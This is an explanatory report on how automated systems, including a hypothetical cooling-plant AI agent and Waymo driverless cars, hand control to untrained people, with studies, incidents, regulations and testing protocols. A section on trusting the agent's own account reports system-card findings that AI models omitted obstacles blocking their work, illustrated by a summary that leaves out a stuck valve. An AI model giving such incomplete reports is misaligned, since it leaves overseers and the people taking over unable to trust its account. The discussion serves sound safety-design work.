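Researchers have tried adding an early warning, a reason or both to the beep that asks a driver to take over. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, put 23 people aged 21 to 29 in a driving simulator, where they played a number game on a tablet while the car drove itself towards roadworks. Another vehicle then behaved dangerously, for example by swerving between lanes. A beep 15 seconds before the roadworks always meant that the participant had to take over. Each participant experienced four versions:

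| Version | 30 seconds before the roadworks | 15 seconds before |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep |
| Advance notice | "Please pay attention to the road," and notice of a request in 15 seconds | Beep |
| Reason | Nothing | Beep, then a spoken reason |
| Advance notice and reason | The spoken reason | Beep |

Thirteen participants ranked the combination of advance notice and reason first, and eight ranked advance notice alone first. Nobody ranked the beep alone first, and 16 ranked it last. Every version with advance notice ranked significantly higher than every version without it, but adding a reason made no significant difference, with or without advance notice. These comparisons suggest that drivers mainly want time, although the paper's title and headline result suggest that they want reasons.

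Giving reasons also had drawbacks. One participant understood the beep but then forgot to take over "because the explanation distracted me." Wiehr and colleagues' example describes the other car's lane changes, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and only then mentions taking over. In English translation it has 35 words, which at 150 words a minute would take 14 of the 15 seconds available. Even with the extra 15 seconds, eight participants said the combined version took too long or contained too much information. Participants rated time pressure lowest with advance notice alone, at 2.5 out of 20, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 for the other versions.

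The experiment measured preferences, trust and workload, but it does not report how quickly or safely people took over. Feng cites an experiment on takeover information to show that drivers may rate a display more highly without understanding the situation any better, so preferences can be misleading here.

Wiehr and colleagues summarise earlier experiments that did measure behaviour. When a sound warned drivers well in advance, they looked at the road more and put aside their other task sooner. Drivers who received early advice about a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and kept a longer time to collision. In another experiment, people preferred to hear why the car was acting ("obstacle ahead") rather than what it was doing ("the car is braking"). Together, the results favour an early warning and a clearly stated action, with a reason of two or three words if there is time.

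The participants had learned what the beep meant before they started, but the guard will not have, so a sound can only attract attention and words must follow it. The panel should speak the words as well as display them, as a defibrillator does, because the guard may be across the room when the alarm starts. One participant suggested a beep for attention, then the notice, then another beep at the moment of transfer. A plant could follow this pattern, using a different tone for the second beep to signal that control has transferred.

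### Requests written by a language model

A language model can adapt a takeover request to the driver and the situation, and can answer questions about it. Feng discusses several early attempts. In 2025, one team used a language model to tailor warnings to the driver's profile, and another team used a language model to persuade drivers to change what they were doing during the drive. A 2026 test-track experiment found that conversation with an AI affected how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared. These studies don't establish whether drivers then take over better.

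Feng points out that evidence for a fixed warning does not apply to a conversation, because each question and answer takes time and attention while the car keeps moving. A model may also change the meaning when it rephrases a sentence. "Start basic cooling", "You can start basic cooling" and "Basic cooling may help" could all come from the same instruction. The first requires the guard to act, the second only gives permission, and the third sounds like a guess. A designer can test one fixed sentence on fifty guards, but a model that writes a new sentence each time may produce one nobody has tested.

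The designer should therefore write and test the message for the guard in advance. Generated language is more useful afterwards, when the engineer has time to ask the agent what happened.

### Can the agent's own account be trusted?

Recent evidence from software work gives reason to doubt that an agent's handover message will mention every problem it met. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

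These tests covered office and programming tasks, and nobody has shown that an agent running a cooling plant would omit obstacles at the same rate. But the finding matters for takeover because whatever blocked the agent will often block the guard too. Suppose the agent tried to start chiller 1 at 2:50 a.m. and a stuck valve prevented it. The agent's summary reads, "Chiller 2 is running and the servers are within limits," which is true but leaves out the valve. The guard presses the button for the backup chiller and waits, but the same stuck valve keeps it from starting.

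An omission is harder to notice than a false statement. If the summary claimed that chiller 1 was running, the guard could check by going to listen to it. An omission gives the guard nothing to check, just as nothing in the nurses' handover in Tampa pointed to the clerk's mistake.

The agent can also lose facts before it writes its account. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions the software replaces earlier text with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep separate notes to preserve these details. An agent that has run a plant for weeks may depend on many rounds of summaries, any of which could omit the stuck valve. Better instructions and notes should make omissions rarer, but the guard cannot tell whether tonight's account is complete.

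### Filling the message from logs and sensors

The fields that the guard acts on should bypass the agent, as the panel's temperature and deadline already do. The authority layer can show who has control. A local controller can check whether the backup chiller can start before the panel recommends using it, and the duty roster supplies the phone number.

Fixed wording can also be wrong. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" when both pilots were conscious. Each sentence therefore needs a condition that the panel can check, and the panel must include the sentence only when that condition is met. If no prepared message fits the failure, the panel should give the temperature and the deadline, state that the cause is unknown, and direct the guard to the engineer.

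The agent's prose is still useful. Patterson and colleagues considered the automatic logs of 2004 a supplement to conversation, not a replacement for it, partly because the logs could not pick out significant changes or urgent priorities. A language model often can, and reading its account may save the engineer a great deal of time. The account should appear on the engineer's screen under a label such as "Agent's explanation, not checked". Below it, the authority layer can list every command that the equipment rejected or failed to complete, so that the engineer can see the stuck valve even if the agent's account omits it.

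### One bad message and one good one

Suppose again that it is 3:08 a.m. Chiller 2 is running, the server room is at 27°C and warming by 1°C every four minutes, and the backup chiller is available. Just before it stops, the agent writes this:

> The cooling agent detected an unusual chilled-water reading and has paused optimisation to keep the system stable. Chiller 2 is still running and server temperatures are currently within limits. You may want to check the plant status and consider another control mode if conditions get worse. Support can help if you need it.

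Every sentence in the message is accurate, but the guard will probably go back to the desk. "Paused" suggests the agent will resume by itself. "Within limits" is true at 3:08 but will be false at 3:44. The only advice is optional, depends on a change the guard may not recognise, and does not name a button. A guard who wants help has to find out who "support" is.

A better message uses fixed sentences with measured values:

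> **The servers will overheat unless you act by 3:41 a.m.**
>
> **Automatic control has stopped. No one is controlling the cooling.**
>
> **Press the green BASIC COOLING button now.**
>
> **Leave the switches on the chillers alone. If someone is in danger, press the red wall button.**
>
> **Then call the building engineer: 555 0142.**

The support for each part varies:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
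| Danger and deadline | Drivers preferred earlier notice in the simulator of Wiehr and colleagues. Giving a clock time is a judgement. |
| Who has control | Staff made this visible in the control rooms that Patterson and colleagues describe, and users of the Norwegian ferry were confused about it. |
| One action now | Untrained people do well with defibrillators that give them one task at a time. The word "now" is a judgement, based on drivers who used up extra time before acting. |
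| What not to touch | Judgement. |
| Whom to call | Newcomers asked questions in all four settings. A phone call as a substitute is a judgement. |

The order of the message is also a judgement, although I-PASS too starts with how serious the situation is. When the message is read aloud, the green button comes up after about 12 seconds, which is acceptable because the guard has 33 minutes. A driver with 15 seconds to act would need the action first.

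The fourth line tells the guard to leave the chiller switches alone, because switching a chiller off and on starts the protective timer. It is the riskiest line, since naming a control draws attention to it, and a guard who skims may see "switches on the chillers" and miss "leave alone". A cover over the switches would be better than a warning, and would let the designer delete the line. The message says when to use the red button and never tells the guard to avoid it, because a guard who has just read a prohibition might hesitate to press it for someone caught in a fan.

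Once the guard presses the green button, the panel has to show a new message during the wait, such as "Basic cooling is starting. This takes 3 minutes. Do not press again." When the sensors confirm that the extra cooling is working, the panel can show "Basic cooling is working. The thermostat program has control." If the sensors do not confirm this within three minutes, the alarm should sound again with a new instruction, because the guard may already have put down the phone and started another round of the building.

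## Emergency responders taking over driverless cars

The guard and the cooling plant are invented, but police officers and firefighters have had to take over real machines under similar pressure. When a driverless taxi stops in front of an ambulance, someone at the scene has to move it. Most published cases involve Waymo. None were planned as experiments and only a few were timed, but they show what happens when people have to use a takeover procedure on a busy street.

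Many of these responders had some preparation. Waymo reports that it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person. An officer who has attended a session knows more about the car than the guard knows about the chillers, so someone with no training would probably do worse than the people in these cases.

### Waymo's procedure

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (March 2025 edition) explains how to keep the company's electric Jaguar still, how to drive it away and how to switch it off.

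A Waymo car will not drive itself while a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the parking brake is on or the car is in Park. In practice, a responder has to open a door to keep the car from moving, because the gear selector and parking brake don't respond to people while the car is in autonomous mode. If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely, and a responder who can't wait can break a window.

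An open door works very well as a stop control because everyone knows how to use it, it needs no permission, and people nearby can see that it is open. But nothing visible shows that the door is holding the car in place, so a colleague who shuts it out of habit may release the car. The guide therefore asks responders to keep one door open until they have turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. It also recommends wheel chocks because the car can roll whether or not the automation is on.

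Responders may need to move a stationary car that is blocking a fire engine. To drive it, they must ask Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode. They can phone a hotline, scan a QR code beside either side mirror, or press one of several buttons on the steering wheel. The guide calls the buttons "disengage buttons", but pressing one only starts a call. This is the least clear step in the procedure. Drivers are used to switching off cruise control with a button on the wheel, so a responder could easily believe that pressing one had put the car in manual mode.

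Callers must identify themselves, and staff may ask them to verify who they are. The guide gives no reason, but the check is probably meant to prevent unauthorized people from driving away in a stopped taxi. Designers can't simply drop it, even though it makes the takeover depend on a phone connection and an available staff member.

The start-stop button doesn't work in autonomous mode either. Locking it prevents a passenger from switching off the car in traffic, but the car seems broken to someone who doesn't know about the lock. The dashboard should show why the button is locked, just as the guard's panel should show why a chiller won't restart for four minutes.

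To confirm that the car is in manual mode, the responder tries to change gear or to turn the car on or off. If that works, the responder has control. This is better evidence than an indicator light, which might show only that a command was sent. Sailors do a similar test when they try the steering after switching off a ship's autopilot. If the test fails, the car may not be in manual mode, or the gear selector may not be getting power from the 12-volt battery. The instructions for this step don't mention any message that would tell the responder which problem it is.

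If the car still won't switch off, the guide describes how a fire crew with tools can cut two cables under the front hood and disconnect the high-voltage battery under the rear seat. Once the crew cuts the 12-volt supply, it can't shift the car out of Park, so making the car safe can make it harder to move. When nobody can reach Waymo, the guide allows responders to move the car by any appropriate means, even though this will probably damage its sensors.

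Even a responder who knows this procedure may need a different one for the next car. Waymo has a separate guide for its other vehicle, the Ojai. Police officials in four cities told PERF, a police research organisation, that companies use different vehicles and operating procedures. If responders could hold every car still in the same way and find the release in the same place, they would not have to identify the model first.

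### How long takeovers have taken

On June 7, 2023, a stalled Waymo blocked a fire engine in San Francisco's North Beach. According to the fire department's report, which SFist (2025) quotes from the local news site Mission Local, the crew reached a Waymo employee but needed more than eight minutes to get the car into manual mode.

Two takeovers on January 8, 2025, seem to have gone better. Crowds and official cars had filled Chinatown for the new mayor's inauguration party, and two Waymos got stuck about 20 minutes apart. A person who appeared to be a police officer drove the first one away after it blocked a bus. In the second, an officer sat in the driver's seat and studied the dashboard while colleagues asked, "Are you able to drive?" and "Are you sure?", then drove the car away. SFist describes these takeovers as quick but gives no times, so it's unclear from them how much the procedure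 had improved since 2023.

A takeover in Austin, Texas, is better documented. Early on March 1, 2026, police and ambulances were responding to a mass shooting when a Waymo stopped sideways across a street during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Bystanders shouted at the car, and one suggested getting into it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) uses a video to reconstruct what happened next. A police officer arrived, scanned the QR code and got in after about 30 seconds. The officer took nearly another minute to disengage the automation and drive the car into a parking garage.

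Ninety seconds is a good time for an officer at a chaotic scene, and far better than eight minutes, but it was too slow for the ambulance, which had to find another route. A blocked ambulance can wait only a very short time, and much of that time had passed before the officer reached the car. City officials said the obstruction did not affect patient care.

Waymo may also ask responders to drive away a car that is simply stuck. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which responders took over the company's cars. It also describes a Waymo in Redwood City, California, that couldn't follow when the highway patrol turned traffic around. A Waymo employee wanted the officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for its passenger. Waymo has its own roadside team, but the officers were already there. An officer directing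 traffic around a hazard has a good reason to refuse, so the car needs a safe place to wait if the officer does.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding, and waits until someone answers.

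In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The company had first claimed that these figures were confidential. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often dark signals stranded a car. A summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which probably confuses stops with cars.

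The city had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for responders 31 times, according to the California State Assembly paper, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. According to Futurism, the city's emergency director testified that police had to help clear Waymos from at least four intersections by phoning the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cars that responders had put into manual mode and moved.

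SFCTA's summary reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo's representative told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). These accounts can both be true, because even a few obstructions can do a lot of harm if one of them holds up an ambulance.

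### Why one cause overloads remote help

Waymo's remote assistants answer queries sent by a car and suggest what it should do, but they don't steer it. A smaller Event Response team talks to police and fire crews and can authorise manual mode. Axios reported in March 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Half the assistants worked in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines.

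Seventy people can be plenty when the cars' problems are unrelated. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour. On average, 50 cars then need help at the same moment, and the number exceeds 70 less than 1% of the time. Now suppose a blackout stops 300 cars at dark signals together. The rest of the fleet still produces about 45 requests, so 345 cars compete for 70 people, and the last car waits about four minutes. (Only the numbers of cars and assistants come from Waymo.)

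The real queue can grow faster than this, because a waiting car blocks the traffic behind it and a car that gets through one dark intersection soon reaches another. Waymo's account fits this pattern. Some signals failed as early as noon but caused the fleet little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

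The blackout also gave dispatchers a reason to call when Waymo had the least capacity to help. A responder takes over because remote help hasn't moved the car, but the procedure for taking over also requires remote help. A protective system that shares a sensor with the agent has the same weakness.

Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explained that the confirmation checks dated from the company's early deployment, when caution mattered more than scale. It also said that Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the event. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. The company told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that required new rules.

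Those changes should help in the next blackout, but other emergencies could overload the staff in other ways. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the company had suffered an "operational management failure", since the cars' software seemed to have worked as intended. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake. A legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, raises the possibility that wireless networks fail as well. A car then couldn't send a request for help and a firefighter couldn't request manual mode, so reducing the number of requests wouldn't solve the problem.

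One remedy would be a limited manual mode that works without a phone call. A responder could drive the car at walking pace for 100 metres, enough to clear an intersection, and the car would report the takeover as soon as it had a connection. Thieves would gain little from this, but pranksters might misuse it. The risk is real, since activists immobilised driverless cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A key carried on fire engines would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't help an officer who arrived without one. Both options need testing, but they seem better than a procedure that fails when the phone network is down.

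### Failures of driving and failures of takeover

Obstructions by driverless cars can result from driving failures or takeover failures, though news reports often group the two together. In a driving failure, the car handles a situation badly while its software is in control. In a takeover failure, a person tries to stop or move the car and can't do it in time. Better recognition of emergency scenes would prevent driving failures, but it wouldn't shorten delays in taking over, such as a 53-minute wait on the phone.

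Both kinds occurred in Austin on the night of the shooting. Minutes after the blocked ambulance, firefighters found four or five Waymos lined up at another intersection, with more ambulances behind them. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars didn't move until responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. Not following the hand signals was a driving failure. It became a takeover problem because the responders had no quick way to move several cars at once, and opening the doors would have held them in place.

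An Austin police lieutenant told the city council that the cars obey traffic lights more reliably than officers. In October 2025, another Waymo entered a fire scene in the city, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. The city has logged 248 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, but it doesn't verify the reports, and they mix collisions and near misses with stalled cars, so the total is of little use for assessing takeover. Waymo did not attend the April council meeting but told the Chronicle that it had answered the city's questions and given officials a confidential account of the event, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

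The latest incidents are mainly driving failures. Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, describes a November video of a Waymo in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 17, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

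A responder has almost no way to take over a moving driverless car, because nobody can open its door or scan the code on its window. Waymo designed its cars to pull over when a police car behind them flashes its lights, and to follow responders' usual instructions, but both depend on the car recognising the signal. An officer has little reason to expect that waving will stop a car that has already failed to recognise a roadblock. The only other option is to call someone who can stop the car remotely, but it may be several streets away by the time they answer.

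### California's rules

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced regulations on April 28. Several directly address the problems in Austin and San Francisco.

Since July 1, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's current situation, and responders near the car must also be able to reach such a person through a voice link. The 53-minute wait would have violated this rule. However, neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly paper mentions a deadline for unlocking manual mode once someone has answered. In Austin, unlocking manual mode and making the short drive to the garage together took about twice as long as getting into the car.

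Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically. Companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message, and no more cars may enter. The rule mainly prevents driving failures, since a car that never reaches the scene can't misread a firefighter's signals. The rule doesn't free a car that is already stuck, so responders still need a way to move it by hand.

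The rules are unclear about whether a driverless car must have a manual override. The DMV lists access to manual override systems among its requirements. But according to the Assembly paper, a company's plan for responders must explain how to immobilise the car "when equipped with an override system", and remote staff must be able to help responders use the system if the car has one. That wording makes the override optional. The plan must also explain how responders can drive or remove the car, alone or with remote staff, so a procedure that always requires a phone call seems acceptable.

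Companies must now report *immobilisations*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Each report gives how many minutes passed before a human driver moved the car, what people tried first, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. This could become the best record of real takeover times anywhere. But it excludes cars that eventually drive on by themselves, so it would leave out most of the 1,593 stops in the blackout.

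Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but according to the Assembly paper, no penalty is specified. The DMV has stronger powers. It used to be able to do little except suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it can now also limit the number of cars, their hours or the types of road they use. November's order to leave the freeways was one such restriction.

Another California law, SB 1246, adds fines of up to $10,000. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that cities will be able to penalise companies whose cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and that companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028. Thirty minutes is a very long time in an emergency. According to Waymo, the whole episode with the ambulance in Austin lasted less than three minutes, and the fire crew in North Beach got manual mode after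 a little over eight minutes. The fine therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the worst delays, but not to shorten a takeover from three minutes to one.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas cities can't write their own rules for driverless cars because a 2017 law reserves that power for the state. A 2025 law created a statewide permit that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or revoke. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and closer oversight.

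Austin still depends on the companies' cooperation for much of what happens at a scene. City staff expect them to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. On the night of the shooting, the companies were slow to set up this zone and made it much smaller. The city is asking for quicker setup of these zones, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite violations. These changes would not help an officer already in the driver's seat, although the data could show how long such officers wait.

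On July 8, 2026, the federal road safety regulator wrote to all developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". It complained about cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. These are mostly driving failures, and the letter doesn't cover how a responder should get control of a car. The regulator said it would meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

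*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo declined to comment on the letter and that the regulator had not opened a formal investigation into the problem. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it has begun drafting performance standards for the cars and its first major safety guidance for these companies since 2017.

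Regulators also lack basic figures on remote help. Markey (2026), a US senator, asked seven companies about their remote assistants, but they would not disclose how often these staff intervene. The companies' standards for connection delays and requirements for staff also varied. Markey accepts that remote assistants may make the cars safer and asked the regulator to investigate how companies use them. A city can't estimate how many assistants a blackout would require, or how long a firefighter would wait for one, without knowing how often assistants intervene on an ordinary day.

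## Testing whether a non-specialist can take over

California's new reports on immobilised cars will show how long people take to move one, but only after it has blocked a street. Designers can collect such figures earlier by making a simulated system fail in front of people who have never seen it and watching what they do. Researchers used much the same method to test how untrained people use defibrillators. Plants and vehicles are harder to test because they can fail in many more ways and what counts as success is less obvious.

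### What to measure

A simulation of the guard's 3:08 a.m. failure, with 33 minutes left to press the green button for basic cooling, can provide four measures.

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct answers about what is still working, who or what has control, and what will happen if nobody acts |
| Time to first correct action | Minutes from the alarm until the guard presses the green button; anyone who never presses it stays in the results |
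| Harmful actions | Number of actions from a list written before the test, such as switching a chiller off and on |
| End state | Whether the server room stays below 36°C for the rest of the simulated night |

A guard can do well on one measure and badly on another. One may press the green button within 20 seconds only because it is the brightest thing on the panel. Another may explain the situation perfectly and then restart chiller 2, hoping to help it. A third may press every button in turn and cool the server room by luck.

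A sensible rule would count people as successful only if they took the right action in time, did nothing on the harmful list and left the plant in a safe state. If 18 of 20 people save the servers but two of those 18 also restart a chiller, which is on the harmful list, the score is 16. The pass mark need not include understanding, since a guard can do the right thing without it. Understanding is still worth measuring because it helps explain the failures and shows which successes were guesses.

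### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

The best-known way to measure understanding is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988 for evaluating aircraft displays. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions covering all three parts of situation awareness. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

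The guard might have to answer these:

- Is anything still cooling the servers?
- Who or what is controlling the plant?
- What will happen in the next hour if nobody does anything?

Each question needs an "I don't know" option. A guard who admits to being lost will probably phone the engineer, while one who is confidently wrong may go straight to the wrong switch. The testers should therefore report "I don't know" answers separately from wrong ones.

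Critics of SAGAT object that blanking the screens makes it a test of memory. An operator may not remember a pressure but know where to look it up, which is often good enough. They also object that the freeze interrupts the work and may change what the person does afterwards. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the operator's answers while the work continues, though its questions also interrupt people. Endsley, who developed SAGAT and so has an interest in defending it, has replied that in most experiments the freezes had no measurable effect on performance. Her 2021 review of both methods found that SAGAT detected differences between conditions more often.

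For a newcomer, a bigger problem is that the questions give hints. A guard who never wondered who has control will start to wonder when a tester asks. The simplest solution is to split the participants into two groups. The first group works through the failure without interruption, and only their actions count towards the success rate. For the second group, the simulation freezes after about a minute and the trial ends with the questions. Half of the second group could answer with the panel still visible, which would show whether the panel lacked the information or the person had forgotten it.

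### Why satisfaction ratings are weak evidence

People's own reports of whether they found a panel clear can be misleading, though they are much easier to collect than measurements of performance. Data from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, show this. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, had students work in a simulated control room, either at a desk with a mouse or standing at a wall of touchscreens. The touchscreen group reported less effort and rated their own performance higher, but they carried out only 28% of the control actions correctly, compared with 60% for the desk group.

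A designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the worse interface. Ratings can't show that people are able to take over, but they are worth collecting after the participant has finished because they can reveal that an alarm is annoying enough for someone to unplug it.

### What novices and former operators did differently

The NRC set up this research programme partly because licensed operators are scarce and expensive to test. It wanted to know whether students could stand in for them. The experiments used three tasks taken from emergency procedures:

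- *Checking* meant finding a valve or light and reporting its state.
- *Detection* meant watching a gauge for five minutes and acknowledging each of 60 small changes.
- *Response implementation* meant finding a valve and opening or closing it.

Hughes and colleagues recruited 156 students with no experience of power plants. The students had two attempts at each of three training stages and needed at least 80% to pass each one. Four failed, and the other 152 used panels with fewer controls and simpler labels than the real ones. Eighteen former operators from civil and naval reactors, all employed by the NRC, then trained for about two hours and did the same kinds of tasks on touchscreens with the full panels.

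| Result on touchscreens | Students | Former operators (two crew roles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge changes detected | 48% | 48% and 33% |
| Control actions carried out correctly | 28% | 84% and 82% |

Both groups found detection the most demanding task, and the operators were no better at it than the students, so years of experience don't seem to help much with monitoring gauges. The operators were about three times as accurate as the students at working the controls, even though their panels were more crowded. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were so few operators and the panels differed, but the gap is too large to ignore.

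Some of the scores understated the former operators' skill. Students completed 83% to 91% of their spoken exchanges correctly, while the operators completed only about two-thirds. Several operators consistently left out the name of the person they were addressing, which the script required. Some also waited 30 to 45 seconds after a gauge crossed its limit to make sure the reading was stable before reporting it. A test that scores speed or adherence to a script can penalise good judgement, so the guard's test should score what happens to the plant.

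Student assistants who had each completed 30 sessions on the simulator performed best, ahead of the former operators, only one of whom came from the plant that the simulator imitated. Operators who had worked with other types of reactor had the most trouble learning the task, and made mistakes about colours and switch directions. Skill on a similar machine can therefore be a handicap, so a test of the guard's panel should include technicians from other buildings as well as people with no technical background.

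Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, compared how demanding 71 students and 18 former operators rated their work on the same kind of simulator. They found no significant difference in overall workload, but their data don't justify their conclusion that trained novices can serve as models of experts. The operators' ratings typically varied by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, so a comparison of 71 people with 18 could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Similar workload also doesn't imply similar performance, as the control actions show.

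In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) also analyzed data from another 30 operators, who used a full-size simulator with physical switches. They concluded from that experiment that results from digital simulators carry over to physical control rooms under some conditions. This is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants to start with a mock-up of the guard's panel on a tablet.

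A Korean comparison found a smaller gap in a simpler task. According to slides from Idaho National Laboratory, 20 nuclear engineering students and 20 licensed operators used a simplified simulator called the Rancor Microworld. The students made six errors in 1,370 indicator readings, and the operators made none in 1,417. The students had taken courses in reactor control and simulator operation, so they were much better prepared than the guard.

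The NRC's experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a novice can work out what is wrong and choose a response, which is likely to be the hardest part for the guard. An experimenter playing the senior operator told each participant what to do next, and the researchers deliberately excluded tasks that required knowledge of the plant. The results do support using novices to compare displays and find confusing controls.

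### How other fields test with users

Before a new nuclear control room goes into service in the United States, the NRC expects an *integrated system validation*. Crews work through normal operation, equipment failures and accidents in a simulator that combines the real displays, procedures and staffing. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guidance, calls for participants who represent the plant's actual operators. It warns against using the designer's own staff, people who took part in earlier tests, or crews picked for their skill. Each run occupies a whole crew, so the samples are small. The same kind of test suits the guard's panel, with untrained participants to represent its users.

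The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on medical devices is closer to what the guard needs, because patients and their relatives use many of these devices. It recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Participants carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, without help and in realistic conditions. They get training only if real users would, and the test takes place after a delay that gives them time to forget some of it. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then ask each participant what led to them.

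A test with 15 people is enough to find common problems, but it will often miss rarer ones. If a flaw trips up one user in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will run into it, but if it affects one in 50, the chance is only 26%.

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical systems in cars, gives car makers a more explicit target. It classes a failure as "normally controllable" if at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm. Its guidance treats a test in which all 20 drivers succeed as suitable evidence for this class, although it notes that this result demonstrates a success rate of only about 85%. The guidance adds that testing for the next class, which requires 99%, may be infeasible because it would need so many drivers.

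### A protocol for the guard's panel

These methods can be combined to test whether strangers can take over. The full combination is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried on an agent that runs a plant.

The testers recruit participants who have never seen the panel, such as guards, cleaners, firefighters and technicians, including some who are older or are reading in a second language. The NRC's student experiments admitted only people with normal colour vision, but the person on duty at night may be colour-blind. Nobody should have to pass a training course to stay in the sample. If the building gives new guards a 15-minute introduction, participants get the same one, preferably weeks before the test.

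Each participant starts with another job, such as watching camera feeds and filling in a visitor log, and an alarm interrupts it after 20 to 40 minutes. The consent form says that equipment may fail during the session but not which equipment or when. Participants have to walk between a real panel and real buttons, which are in realistic places but connected to a simulated plant.

**Stress.** Hughes and colleagues report that the NRC's tasks caused little stress and that workload was mostly low to moderate. A takeover test needs to be more stressful. Testers can use an alarm at its real volume, a ringing phone and a bonus for saving the servers, and they can run some sessions at 3 a.m. with people who normally work nights. They should not make anyone believe that a real person is hurt. Participants can leave at any time, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. Testers can measure heart rate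 and give a short questionnaire to check whether participants felt stressed, though the stress will still be milder than in a real emergency.

Designers tend to test the failures they have prepared for. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 45 students work with an automated procedure that handled 25 steps. The procedure gave the wrong result on two of the checking steps but never on the detection or control steps, because there were too few of those. The experiment therefore couldn't show how people would cope with a mistake in detection or control. For the guard's panel, an outside engineer should choose at least one failure from incident records and keep it secret from the designers until the test.

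The set should also include failures with different right answers, so that no single habit always works:

| What happens | Right response | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and chiller 2 can't keep up | Press the green button | Wait for the agent to restart |
| The same failure, with a pump rattling loudly | Press the green button and leave the red one alone | Press the red button, which stops all cooling |
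| A dummy's arm is caught in a fan | Press the red button | Protect the servers first |
| Basic cooling has already started, but the alarm is still sounding | Leave the plant alone and call the engineer | Return control to the agent |
| The outside engineer's failure | Written down before the test | Unknown |

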